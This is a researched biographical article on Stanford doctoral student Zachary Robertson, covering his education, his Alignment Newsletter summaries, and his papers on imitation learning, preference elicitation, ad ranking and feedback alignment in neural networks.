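# Zachary Robertson: education, alignment writing and research

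## Education, positions and doctoral work at Stanford

Zachary Robertson is a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University. He works in Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR), Sanmi Koyejo's research group, and describes himself on its site as "working primarily on scalable oversight". Scalable oversight is a part of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers in this area look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check.

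Developers usually train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developers then train the model toward the kind of answer people preferred. This works only as far as people can judge the answers. In its call for grant proposals, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI imagined a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, more than any human reviewer could reliably pass as safe. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, point to less extreme cases that already exist in scientific peer review and technical analysis, where the person in charge often lacks the expertise to verify what an AI system has written. A common remedy is to have a second AI system do the judging, but then somebody has to check the second system, and Robertson and Koyejo worry about AI systems evaluating each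 other without any check against the truth.

Robertson came to this problem by a roundabout way, through applied mathematics, robot arms, chip factories and advertising auctions.

### Texas and Chicago

Robertson earned an associate degree in science at Lone Star College, a community college in Texas, between October 2013 and May 2016. That autumn he entered the University of Chicago with a scholarship from the Jackie Robinson Foundation, and he graduated with honors in computational and applied mathematics in June 2020. The Lone Star degree and the exact months of nearly all his posts appear only in a CV that Robertson dated 17 April 2026. The evidence for his time at Chicago and his first two research jobs is his own account, which he gives in several places. From Illinois onward, the universities' own pages confirm the main points.

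As an undergraduate, he worked with four co-authors on a 2018 paper about Echelle++, a program that simulates the spectra an astronomical instrument would record. He spent that summer as an analyst at Allen and Company, a New York investment bank, where he helped evaluate quantum computing startups and cryptocurrencies.

In June 2019, Robertson joined the Robot Intelligence through Perception Lab at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago for a year. He put a model for sparse-depth completion on a robot, where it filled in the rest of a scene from distances the robot measured at scattered points. He also trained a simulated robot arm to pick up blocks from a table when told to in ordinary language. He and Matthew Walter wrote a paper on training a robot to copy a demonstrator it can only watch. In September 2019, while still an undergraduate, he began contributing to the Alignment Newsletter,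 a digest of AI alignment research.

The rest was theory, including Robertson's honors thesis on regret in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Regret is the best achievable reward minus the reward the program actually gets. Seven years later, *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) applied the same subtraction to an AI judge, to measure how much the judge loses when the rule it uses to compare answers is worse than the best one available.

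From June 2020 to March 2021, Robertson was a research intern at Lam Research, a company in Fremont, California, that makes chip-manufacturing equipment. He applied reinforcement learning to the flow of wafers, the thin discs that carry the chips, through production. He worked with OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for building simulated environments in which a program can practice. This job is the least documented of his technical posts, and his own list of publications has no paper on manufacturing. The work was ordinary machine learning, in which an engineer expresses a goal as a number and trains a program to increase it. Factories can usually express their goals this way, but his next research concerned people who can't.

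### Illinois, Google and Koyejo

Robertson started a master's degree in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in August 2020, while still at Lam, and finished it in May 2022. A GEM fellowship and a Wing Kai Cheng fellowship supported him. *Zachary Robertson*, a short profile from his department, the Siebel School, describes his subject as the design of "human-centered evaluation metrics for machine learning" and lists Koyejo as his supervisor.

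Koyejo also advised the thesis, *Probabilistic performance metric elicitation* (Robertson, 2022). In it, Robertson worked out which errors an expert minds most by asking the expert to choose between pairs of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. The topic was already established in Koyejo's circle; he had chaired the committee for an Illinois doctoral thesis on metric elicitation the year before. Robertson's version allowed for experts who sometimes answer wrongly. He took from it the habit of treating each judgment as unreliable and still drawing a sound conclusion from many of them, which is close to what anyone relying on AI judges must do.

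From April to August 2022 he was a student researcher at Google. He gives his employer as Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, on the STAIR site, but only as "Google" on his CV and home page. The Illinois department also lists only "Google". His task was to design "tractable surrogates for welfare maximization" for the models that predict whether a user will click on an ad.

In 2023, Robertson, Koyejo, Boxiang Lyu and Zhe Feng published a paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, on predicting ad clicks so that auctions maximize welfare. When several advertisers compete for a place on a page, the value of showing an ad depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser and how likely a click is. Welfare is the total of that value. An auction can't maximize welfare if the click predictions put the ads in the wrong order, and a model can be accurate on average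 and still get the order wrong where it matters. Welfare is awkward to train on directly because it jumps when two ads swap places and stays flat otherwise. A model can instead learn from a surrogate, a smoother objective built so that doing well on it means doing well on welfare.

The link to Robertson's present work is probably his time at Google. Auction theory is part of mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to produce the result the designer wants. In a good auction, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. In his later research, Robertson has looked for a scoring rule under which an AI system similarly does best by reporting what it actually found.

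According to Stanford Medicine's *Sanmi Koyejo*, Koyejo was an associate professor at Illinois before becoming an assistant professor at Stanford, and he keeps an adjunct post at Illinois. In an interview, Stanford Engineering's *Sanmi Koyejo*, he said he moved because of Stanford's strength in machine learning and AI. His faculty page doesn't give the date of the move, but Robertson's record narrows it down a little. Koyejo advised Robertson's thesis, which Illinois issued on 25 April 2022, and Robertson says Koyejo was supervising him in a Stanford lab from that September. The two therefore seem to have moved at about the same time, though Koyejo may have left Illinois earlier and continued to advise the thesis.

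Koyejo has been his research adviser since Robertson's master's, and the two share an interest in measurement. Koyejo describes the aim of his lab, STAIR, as building "measurement-theoretic foundations" for trustworthy AI, which covers evaluating AI systems, holding algorithms to account and learning from data while protecting people's privacy. The lab applies this work in areas including healthcare and brain imaging. Koyejo has also taught a Stanford course on machine learning from human preferences, and Robertson's thesis covers the same subject under a broader name.

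### The doctorate and the OpenAI grant

Robertson began his doctorate in September 2022, with fellowships from the School of Engineering and the EDGE program. His first Stanford papers continue his work from Illinois and Google. In 2023 he published work on inferring the preferences of people who are unsure of them, the advertising paper, and a small pilot study of whether GPT-4 could help peer reviewers. A 2024 paper on how neural networks learn is somewhat separate from this work.

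Oversight became a prominent theme in his work in 2024. That summer he presented a workshop paper on using language models to get truthful information from participants. In July he gave a talk on the same theme at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, this time with "oversight" in the title. His work with Koyejo on scoring AI answers without an answer key followed in 2025. He has also had a junior role in larger projects, including one on what it takes for an AI evaluation to measure what it is meant to measure and another on making social media rankings reflect users' values.

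The change of emphasis coincides with a grant from a $10 million program, funded by OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on keeping superhuman AI systems aligned and safe. The funders offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and welcomed applicants who had never worked on alignment. One of the research directions they named was scalable oversight, which they defined more narrowly than usual as how AI systems can help humans evaluate the output of other AI systems. Northwestern University gave its researchers a deadline of 18 February 2024. Robertson reports that STAIR won $500,000 and that he was lead author of the proposal, responsible for "idea and writing".

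OpenAI published its call for proposals before there were any winners, so the size of the grant and Robertson's part in writing the proposal rest on his CV and home page. Koyejo thanks OpenAI for funding in their joint 2025 paper, along with the National Science Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and others, and his Stanford University biography mentions research money from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but neither identifies the grant. OpenAI's support for Koyejo's research is therefore well attested, and the half-million-dollar figure is plausible and well within the program's range. The grant Robertson says he helped write went to the lab; OpenAI had a separate $150,000 fellowship for individual graduate students. He makes a similar claim, only on his CV, about a 2023 award to the lab from Microsoft's program for research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

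### Data annotators

In the same period, Robertson turned his attention to data annotators, who provide human feedback and label, tag and transcribe the material companies use to train AI models. Some of them spend their days sorting violent or sexual content so that the model will learn to avoid it. In *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Robertson recalled that he first became interested through an article about underpaid annotators and the disturbing things they had to look at. He thought the machine learning community was not fully aware of how much annotators contribute.

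From September 2023 to May 2024 he led WellLabeled, a student group on the question, under an HAI program that gives each project up to $1,000. His teammates were Mohammadmahdi Honarmand from mechanical engineering, Nava Haghighi from computer science and Jon Qian from the business school. They met representatives of Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells labeled data, and of Turkopticon, a worker-run nonprofit that supports people who do piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. At Turkopticon they heard of a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, with no guidance and no chance to consent beforehand. Robertson argued that the freedom to pick another task isn't worth much to some annotators, because this work is their main income and the worst material may come with the best pay on offer.

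He then signed up as an annotator. OpenAI paid him $100 an hour to write hard questions that would test ChatGPT's reasoning, but he had read reports of contractors elsewhere earning $1 to $2. He concluded that annotation includes both graphic work that pays little and abstract work that pays well because only experts can do it. His own rate and press reports are thin evidence for the size of the pay gap, but they show that "data annotation" covers jobs with almost nothing in common. Robertson's CV also lists OpenAI among the organizations whose people the group interviewed, while Stanford HAI mentions only his paid work for the company.

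The group proposed several practical measures. Companies could blur graphic images before anyone sees them, leaving enough visible for a worker to recognize what is wrong. They could also tell workers in advance what an assignment contains, let them switch to a less toxic one, and help those harmed by the work. Robertson wanted these measures to become standards for the whole industry. He also suggested that red teaming, where the annotator tries to provoke a model into bad behavior, may leave workers more in control than content moderation does. That last idea is the most doubtful, since a red teamer who succeeds still has to read the model's output. The standards would also cost money in a business that competes on price, which may be why companies had not already adopted the simple fixes.

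Robertson calls WellLabeled an advocacy group for annotators' rights. HAI describes something closer to a year of inquiry by four students that ended in recommendations. He later gave an invited talk on the subject at FloodGate in San Francisco in September 2024. He argued that annotation matters for reasons beyond working conditions, telling HAI that it is "where we add in our values as a society", the stage at which people can still direct how AI adapts to their norms. His earlier thesis was about learning from experts' comparisons, and WellLabeled looked at who makes such comparisons and on what terms.

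### Status in 2026

Robertson was still at Stanford in the autumn of 2026, four years after he arrived. His April 2026 CV gives no end date for his doctorate or his research assistant post, and Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's undated roster lists him among its current doctoral students. The most recent evidence is his single-author paper from September 2026, which gives his affiliation as Stanford's computer science department.

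## Writing for the Alignment Newsletter and the forums

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, about a year and a half before Robertson began writing for it. Each issue consisted mostly of short summaries of new papers and blog posts. Many summaries were followed by a separately labeled opinion, so readers could tell the summarizer's views from the source's claims. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, Shah wrote most of the content, and the newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022.

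Shah also posted the issues on two websites where much of the public discussion of AI alignment took place. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning and AI, and anyone can sign up and post. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for research. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), his index on LessWrong, lists 173 numbered issues, nearly all of which appear on both sites. Shah posted every issue, including those with summaries written by other people.

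### Joining and leaving

In a call for contributors on the Alignment Forum in late summer 2019, Shah wrote that he had a backlog of more than 100 articles and was publishing the newsletter only every other week. He also wanted help because he had developed idiosyncratic beliefs and thought he had become worse at reading other people's posts from their point of view. He was looking for people who would probably write at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month. Applicants had to send a sample summary and opinion by September 6, and Shah told them they might be paid.

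Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah had started the newsletter, announced on 28 September, three weeks after the deadline, that the new arrangement was in place. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) mentions eight active summarizers, a formal application process and the option of pay for everyone who helped. Robertson says he began working for the newsletter that month and lists CHAI as the organization. He probably joined by answering Shah's call, although CHAI did not name the eight and he doesn't describe how he was hired.

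The end date on Robertson's CV, September 2023, is harder to reconcile with the newsletter's history. It would make his term four years, but the newsletter stopped after issue 171 in January 2022 and did not return until July. In *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio edition, Shah then apologized for the gap and admitted he had been "a bit tired of writing it". Issue 173, which he released on the podcast on 21 July 2022, is the last in both the podcast feed and the LessWrong index, so no issues appeared in the last fourteen months of Robertson's stated term. Perhaps nobody formally ended the arrangement, but he can have written for published issues for a little under three years at most.

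### The summary by "Zach"

Contributors to the Alignment Newsletter signed with their first names. Shah signed as "Rohin", and one issue has a summary by "Nicholas". Issue 94, from spring 2020, has one by "Zach".

Zach is very probably Robertson, but this is an inference because the item gives no surname. The first name and dates fit, and so does the narrow subject of how a program can imitate an expert from the situations the expert passes through, without seeing the expert's actions. A few months later, Robertson published a paper on that problem that aimed to improve one of the rival algorithms in Zach's summary.

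Zach's item is about *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, by Tanmay Gangwani and a co-author. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Most methods assume that the expert and the learner act in the same environment. That assumption often fails in robotics, where engineers train a program in a simulator and then run it on a real machine with slightly different friction or weight. A push that was right for the expert may then be wrong for the learner, so the expert's exact actions are a poor guide, but the sequence of positions the expert went through may still be a good one.

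Two earlier methods each solved part of the problem. GAIL, which can work from positions alone, trains a second network to tell learner from expert and rewards the learner when that network mistakes its behavior for the expert's. AIRL tries to recover the reward the expert was pursuing, which helps the learned behavior carry over to new conditions, but it was not designed for demonstrations without actions. In Gangwani's method, I2L, the learner uses a generalized form of AIRL to imitate an intermediate buffer of examples. Another network, a Wasserstein critic, estimates how far the buffer is from the expert's demonstrations, and the algorithm uses that estimate to bring the two closer together.

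Zach reported that a simulated four-legged robot trained this way could cope with changed gravity. On standard simulated tasks, I2L did consistently better than GAIL, AIRL and an algorithm called BCO when gravity, friction or density changed.

Zach thought the main contribution was a new mathematical bound that lets AIRL learn without access to actions. He liked the buffer, which he expected to make training more stable, and found it "aesthetically interesting" that the method used tricks from elsewhere. He thought the results were promising for moving robots from simulation to reality and wanted a follow-up that tested this. His one complaint was that Gangwani had not done an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method one at a time to find out which matter. The complaint is fair, but it also weakens his praise for the buffer, since without an ablation nobody could tell how much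 the buffer contributed.

Robertson's opinion is a competent technical review that doesn't discuss the dangers of AI. Shah ran the item under the heading "Learning human intent". Imitation is relevant to alignment because a system that can work out what people want by watching them needs fewer explicit instructions. The lead item of the same issue covered a much broader topic, John Wentworth's argument that the central problem of alignment is translating between human concepts and an AI system's very different ones. Shah disagreed with it in his opinion. Robertson's technical focus matches his description of his job as covering "advances in machine learning", but a single item is slim evidence of what he thought about alignment in general.

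Issue 94 received no comments on LessWrong. Robertson mentions no forum posts or comments of his own on his home page or CV, so it is unclear whether he wrote any. The newsletter would have been a likely route to both forums, but he doesn't describe it that way.

### Inferring the missing actions

Elsewhere in issue 94, Shah summarized a contest to train programs to play Minecraft with limited computing power and practice. A team that only imitated human players came second with 42.41 points, while one that used only reinforcement learning came eighth with 8.25. Imitation can greatly reduce the amount of practice needed, which is useful for real robots because their practice is expensive. *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Robertson and Walter, 2020), the paper from Robertson's year in the Chicago robotics lab, starts from the same idea.

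The simplest kind of imitation is behavioral cloning. The learner gets a list of situations, each with the action the expert took, and trains a network to predict the action from the situation. The network becomes the learner's policy, its rule for what to do. But cloning needs a record of the actions, and most demonstrations don't have one. A YouTube video of somebody stacking boxes shows how the arms moved but not the motor commands that would make a robot move the same way.

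In 2018, Faraz Torabi, Garrett Warnell and Peter Stone proposed a way around this called behavioral cloning from observation (BCO). The robot first moves at random and records each situation, the action it took and the situation that followed. It uses these records to train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one situation to the next. The robot then applies this model to the expert's demonstrations to fill in the missing actions, and does ordinary behavioral cloning with the predicted actions as labels.

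The weak point is the random movement. A four-legged robot that moves at random will seldom get into the positions of a walking one, so it learns little about the movements it will have to label. It needs a huge number of attempts to make up for this, and some of them could do damage on a real machine.

Robertson and Walter's version, BCO*, drops the random stage. It starts from a small set of demonstrations that do include the actions, enough to train a first policy that may be nearly useless. The robot runs this policy and records what happens. BCO* uses the new records to improve the inverse dynamics model, relabels the large set of demonstrations with the improved model, and trains a better policy on the new labels. It repeats this cycle until the policy stops improving. A better policy also helps improve the inverse model, because it takes the robot into situations more like the expert's,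 where the model most needs data.

Others had already proposed training both parts together. Torabi's group described a variant that keeps training after the first round, and Chao Yang and colleagues tested concurrent training in 2019 with poor results. Robertson and Walter attributed those results to the random policy Yang's group started from. They contributed a better starting policy and an analysis of how good it has to be.

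### How good a start the robot needs

The analysis depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the robot picks a wrong action and an expert takes over immediately afterwards. Robertson and Walter write u/2 for the most that this one slip can add to the total cost of the task. If the task has T steps and the robot errs on a fraction ε of them, the mistakes add at most

½ · u · T · ε

to the expert's cost. When the robot can recover from a slip, u is small and the damage grows in step with the length of the task. When a slip is fatal, as at the edge of a cliff, u is about as large as T and the damage can grow with the square of the length.

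The same u determines how much the robot learns from its own practice. Only experience that resembles the expert's is of much use for labeling the demonstrations, and a policy with error rate ε collects at least 1 − uε as much of it as an expert would. If u = 5, a policy that errs 10% of the time still collects at least half as much useful experience as an expert, but at a 20% error rate the guaranteed share is zero. Robertson and Walter therefore require a starting error rate below 1/u and call a policy that meets this condition "recurrent".

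If the robot collected all its practice in one round, a start close to the limit would be very costly. In the same example, going from 19% errors to 19.9% would multiply the practice needed by ten. Repeated rounds soften this, since each improvement in the policy makes the next round's experience more useful. To get from a starting error rate ε₀ to a target ε, the robot needs an amount of data that grows in proportion to

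u²K · log[(1/ε − u) / (1/ε₀ − u)] + K/ε²

where K measures how hard the inverse dynamics model is to learn. The bad start now appears only inside a logarithm, so the slide from 19% to 19.9% adds a fixed amount to the total and no longer multiplies it. This is the mathematical case for training the two parts concurrently. The proof treats the rounds as one continuous process and drops constants, so it can show how the need for data grows but can't give an engineer the number of trials to plan for.

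It also assumes a nearly unlimited supply of demonstrations without actions, and experts who sometimes make mistakes. The mistakes are needed because they let the experts show how to recover. Whether the method beats collecting more labeled demonstrations depends on whether the policy or the inverse model is easier to learn. By Robertson and Walter's rough comparison, if the inverse model is twice as hard to learn as the policy, a useful piece of the robot's own experience is worth half a labeled example from the expert.

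### The tests

Robertson and Walter tested BCO* on three simulated tasks: Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and two that involve walking robots, Ant and Half Cheetah. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Each supplied 30 demonstrations, only a few of which included the expert's actions. BCO* updated its inverse model after every 25 practice episodes. Robertson and Walter averaged the results over five runs.

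The performance scale ran from 0 for random behavior to 1 for the expert. On Mountain Car, BCO* quickly got close to the expert. On Ant it came near expert level with three labeled demonstrations, and on Half Cheetah it did about as well as the expert with noise deliberately added to its actions. Overall, BCO* matched ordinary behavioral cloning that had more than twice as many labels. It also did about as well as Value-DICE, a recent competing method, which had 3 labeled episodes on Ant and 15 on Half Cheetah. GAIL and the original BCO learned little within a million steps of practice.

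The saving in labels is the most convincing of these results. The win over the original BCO is less impressive than it looks, because BCO* gets a few labeled actions and the original gets none. Someone who has only videos can't use BCO* as Robertson and Walter tested it until a person records some demonstrations with the actions included. They also report that BCO* tied with Value-DICE, the strongest competitor.

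When Robertson and Walter retrained the learner on flawless demonstrations, it improved more slowly, and they call noise in the expert "somewhat essential" to their results. On Mountain Car, replacing 1% of the expert's actions with random ones made little difference except to make the expert worse. The noise in all these tests was random, whereas a human demonstrator may make the same mistake every time and never show how to recover from a different one. In some cases the inverse model never became perfectly accurate, which they regard as a limit on any method that learns from observation.

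They had hoped to spare real robots the danger of moving at random. BCO* removes the random stage, but the robot still has to practice with a first policy that may be close to useless. All three tasks were simulations, so the tests couldn't show how much safer BCO* would be on a real robot.

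## Research on human preferences and on how neural networks learn

BCO* copies an expert's behavior, while Robertson's work on preferences, which he began in his master's thesis, uses an expert's decisions to learn what the expert cares about. Software that flags suspicious scans for a doctor can raise a false alarm or miss a tumor. If it is trained only to be right as often as possible, it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Most doctors would consider a missed tumor worse, though they may differ on how much worse.

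People are poor at stating this trade-off as a number, so metric elicitation infers it from their judgments or comparisons. The experts in Robertson's thesis compare whole classifiers, which is also hard because it means comparing tables of error rates. In inverse decision theory, the expert decides individual cases, and a program infers the trade-off from those decisions. In *Learning the Preferences of Uncertain Humans with Inverse Decision Theory*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out how many decisions the program needs to observe. In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) let the program choose the cases.

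### Finding the expert's threshold

Suppose a false positive has a loss of c and a false negative has a loss of 1 − c. If a scan has probability p of showing a tumor, answering "positive" has an expected loss of (1 − p)c and answering "negative" has an expected loss of p(1 − c). "Positive" is at least as good exactly when p ≥ c, so the single threshold c captures a doctor's whole preference between the two errors. A doctor who thinks a missed tumor is nine times as bad as a false alarm has c = 0.1, and should flag every scan with at least a 10% chance of a tumor.

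A computer that knows only that c lies between 0 and 1 can start with a scan where p = 0.5. If the doctor answers "positive", c is at most 0.5, and the computer next picks a scan where p = 0.25. Each answer halves the interval, so after seven answers it is 1/128 wide, which is less than 0.01. Testing thresholds 0.01 apart one by one would take about 100 questions. If the computer can't choose the scans and the probabilities are evenly spread, Laidlaw and Russell's bound gives about 370 decisions to get within 0.01 of c with 95% confidence.

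Robertson and his co-authors describe this as a game between an expert and a machine. In each round the machine presents a case, the expert classifies it, and the machine updates its beliefs about the expert's threshold, τ*. At the end the machine names a threshold τ, and both players receive the same payoff:

−|τ − τ*|

Only the expert knows τ* at the start. The game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In that framework, a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows.

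The payoff is simple, but it penalizes a 0.05 error in the threshold equally everywhere on the scale, even though the same error changes the relative weight of a missed tumor more at 0.10 than at 0.50. Moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15 cuts that weight from 9 to under 6, while moving it from 0.50 to 0.55 cuts it only from 1 to about 0.8.

The main theorem shows that a consistent expert doesn't need to steer the machine by calling some cases differently than in ordinary work, even though the players' shared payoff might seem to reward this. If the machine starts out treating all thresholds as equally likely, the best joint strategy for any number of questions is for the expert to answer honestly and for the machine to ask about the middle of the remaining interval. The proof uses the fact that splitting an interval at a fraction s leaves an expected length of s² + (1 − s)² times the original,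 which is smallest at s = ½. The error therefore shrinks geometrically, whereas a program that only observes can't in general do better than an error proportional to 1/n after n decisions.

Binary search is an old idea, and the noisy version that the machine uses dates from 1963. The gain depends on having p for every case in advance and a case available at whatever p the search requires. A hospital would have to build a model with reliable probabilities before it could ask its doctors the seven questions.

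### Experts who contradict themselves

Real experts are less consistent, so Robertson and colleagues require only that a "positive" answer never becomes less likely as p rises. They prove that any such expert is equivalent to one who draws a threshold at random for each case. For example, an expert who gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time behaves like one who uses the true threshold half the time and otherwise ignores p, saying "positive" or "negative" with equal probability. A panel of doctors with different thresholds also fits this description, and so can a doctor who is missing some of the information.

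With such experts, the machine can't rule out half the interval after one answer, so it keeps a probability for every possible threshold and updates these probabilities after each answer. With an assumed accuracy of 75%, a "positive" answer multiplies the probability of every threshold below p by 1.5 and of every threshold above p by 0.5. (The paper's prose describes this correctly, but its pseudocode swaps the two sides.) The next question is about the median of the updated distribution.

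When the reliability of the answers is unknown, the machine presents several similar cases and takes a majority vote of the answers, stopping once the lead is too large to attribute to chance. With a panel, this method finds the median threshold, and no member gains by exaggerating.

Voting requires many answers near the threshold, where an uncertain expert's answers are nearly random and where most of the machine's queries fall. If the expert's accuracy stays a fixed amount above one half, the error still shrinks exponentially. For the wider class of inconsistent experts, the guaranteed rate is slower than 1/√n. Laidlaw and Russell had already proved a rate of 1/√n for passive observation of some imperfect experts, so the theoretical exponential advantage doesn't extend to most of the experts who made voting necessary.

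The experiments are more encouraging. The cooperative method found the threshold faster than passive observation in simulations with noisy experts, with groups, and with experts who had a distorted view of the data. Robertson and his co-authors also used records of 569 real breast cancer cases, with simulated doctors who looked at 15, 25 or all 30 of the recorded features. After 15 answers, the cooperative method's estimate was off by about 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and the passive method's by 0.17 to 0.19. Doubling the number of answers made little difference in most of these tests, probably because such a small collection often has no case close to the probability the machine should ask about.

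No human expert took part, which the paper gives as its foremost limitation. Other researchers don't seem to have built on the game itself.

### Preferences in advertising and social media

Robertson also worked on two applied papers about what a ranking should reward. One, *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), is connected with his Google internship, and he is third of its four authors. He and his coauthors trained click predictors on pairs of ads, weighting each pair by the difference in the ads' values. They proved that minimizing the expected loss maximizes welfare, without making assumptions about how those values are distributed.

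*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), on which Robertson is fourth of seven authors, describes a way to rank Twitter feeds by human values. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values, such as caring and tradition, and a program ranked the posts by a weighted sum of the scores. Participants then compared this ranking of their own feeds with Twitter's and tried to pick out the value-ranked one, which they would do half the time by guessing. When the program used one value from a questionnaire, 141 people were right in 76.1% of trials. When 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, they were right in 63.4%.

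Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention metric elicitation as another way to handle the trade-offs but chose the simpler weighted sum. People who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. Asking people to judge examples might help them express more complicated preferences, but the study didn't test that.

### Training a network with fixed feedback

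Feedback alignment is a method for training neural networks and, despite its name, is not about AI alignment. Robertson's main paper on it is purely about learning theory.

A neural network passes its input through layers of numerical weights to make a prediction. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends the prediction's error backward through the same weights to work out how each one should change. The brain is unlikely to learn this way, because the return path would need an exact, constantly updated copy of the forward connections. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even when the error travels back through random weights that never change. During training, the forward weights tend to align with the random ones, which makes the feedback useful.

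Robertson and Koyejo (2023), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, a paper they presented at ICML in 2024, found a quantity that limits how this can happen. The simplest case is a network with two layers and no other processing, which turns an input x into the prediction W₂W₁x. Let e be the output error, or more exactly the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. Both methods change the second layer at the rate −e(W₁x)ᵀ. They differ in the first layer:

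- Backpropagation: dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀexᵀ
- Feedback alignment: dW₁/dt = −Bexᵀ

Here B is the fixed random feedback. Under feedback alignment,

d/dt ½‖W₁‖² = −tr(BexᵀW₁ᵀ) = d/dt tr(BW₂)

‖W₁‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the first layer. To get tr(BW₂), multiply each second-layer weight by its feedback counterpart and add up the products; the total is large when the two sets of weights agree. Both sides change at the same rate, so

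½‖W₁‖² − tr(BW₂)

stays constant throughout training. If the squared weights in the first layer grow by 10 in total, the agreement between W₂ and B has to grow by 5. Backpropagation has a weaker counterpart. Putting W₂ᵀ in place of B shows that the squared sizes of the two layers grow by equal amounts, as Simon Du and colleagues had found in 2018.

Robertson and Koyejo prove a more general version, written with the opposite sign. It holds for each neuron separately, in networks of any depth, if the neurons use ReLU or leaky ReLU, common functions that pass positive signals unchanged and block or shrink negative ones. Adding up the neurons gives the formula above. The law is exact only for training in infinitely small steps.

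It also doesn't imply that the first layer will grow. If that layer shrinks, the agreement falls. The total can rise while the angle between W₂ and B widens, because W₂ may be growing faster in unrelated directions. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their theory bounds the alignment without explaining why it increases. Maria Refinetti and colleagues had described part of the process in 2021, in *Align, then memorise*. In their account, the weights of shallow networks first adapt so that the approximate gradient resembles the true one.

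Robertson and Koyejo get a guarantee by choosing the starting weights. In a network with one output, they set each last-layer weight and its feedback to 1 and keep the incoming weights small. The law then prevents any last-layer weight from turning negative, and the cosine of the angle between forward and feedback weights is at least 1/√n for n weights. With 100 weights, the cosine is at least 0.1, so the angle is at most about 84 degrees. The feedback therefore can't point the wrong way, but it may align only weakly with the forward weights.

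Even this much alignment is enough to prove that, in two-layer leaky ReLU networks that sort examples into two categories, the training loss falls to zero at least as fast as 1/t, where t is training time. The proof assumes that a straight boundary can separate the categories with a wide margin, which is rarely true of real images.

### What the experiments found

Robertson and Koyejo first checked the conservation law on handwritten digits, after giving 20% of the training images wrong labels. They divided the conserved quantity by its starting value, so it should have stayed at 1. The law described the wider networks well but the narrowest poorly. With 200 hidden neurons, feedback alignment drifted from 1 by only 0.01 on average, but with 15 neurons it drifted by 1.5.

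They then used two collections of photographs to test whether better alignment improves accuracy. One variant, adaFA, starts with feedback equal to the forward weights and leaves it fixed. Another, sign-FA, keeps updating the feedback to match the signs of the forward weights, but not their sizes.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 50 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 classes |
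|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | 55.2% | 32.6% | 49.6% | 30.9% |
| adaFA | 61.6% | 34.1% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| sign-FA | 74.1% | 48.9% | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Backpropagation | 75.8% | 50.6% | 67.5% | 53.4% |

A good initialization helps with 10 classes but hardly at all with 50. Matching the signs of the feedback weights to those of the forward weights, as sign-FA does, closes most of the gap to backpropagation. But this partly restores the dependence that feedback alignment was meant to avoid, because the feedback path again needs current information about every forward connection, though only its sign.

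### Feedback alignment since 2024

Later results suggest that alignment may not be enough for good learning. In *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) trained a network with two residual blocks (layers that add their output to their input) to recognize small images. With feedback alignment, the error signal had a seemingly good average cosine of 0.48 with the true gradient, but the network reached only 34.5% accuracy, compared with 60.7% with backpropagation. A network whose blocks stayed at their random starting values reached 34.9%, so training the blocks with feedback alignment did not improve accuracy.

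In Robertson and Koyejo's framework, the speed of learning is the product of the size of the true gradient, the size of the feedback update and the cosine of the angle between them. Learning can therefore be slow even when the angle is good if the true gradient has almost vanished, and Hao and colleagues found that the gradient can shrink drastically in deep layers. Hao and colleagues also cite Robertson and Koyejo as showing that feedback alignment has "qualitatively different" implicit biases from backpropagation. In the earlier workshop version, *Layer-Wise Feedback Alignment Is Conserved in Deep Neural Networks*, Robertson and Koyejo (2023) claimed nearly the opposite. They called the biases "akin to" those of gradient descent and disputed the view that the two methods are fundamentally different.

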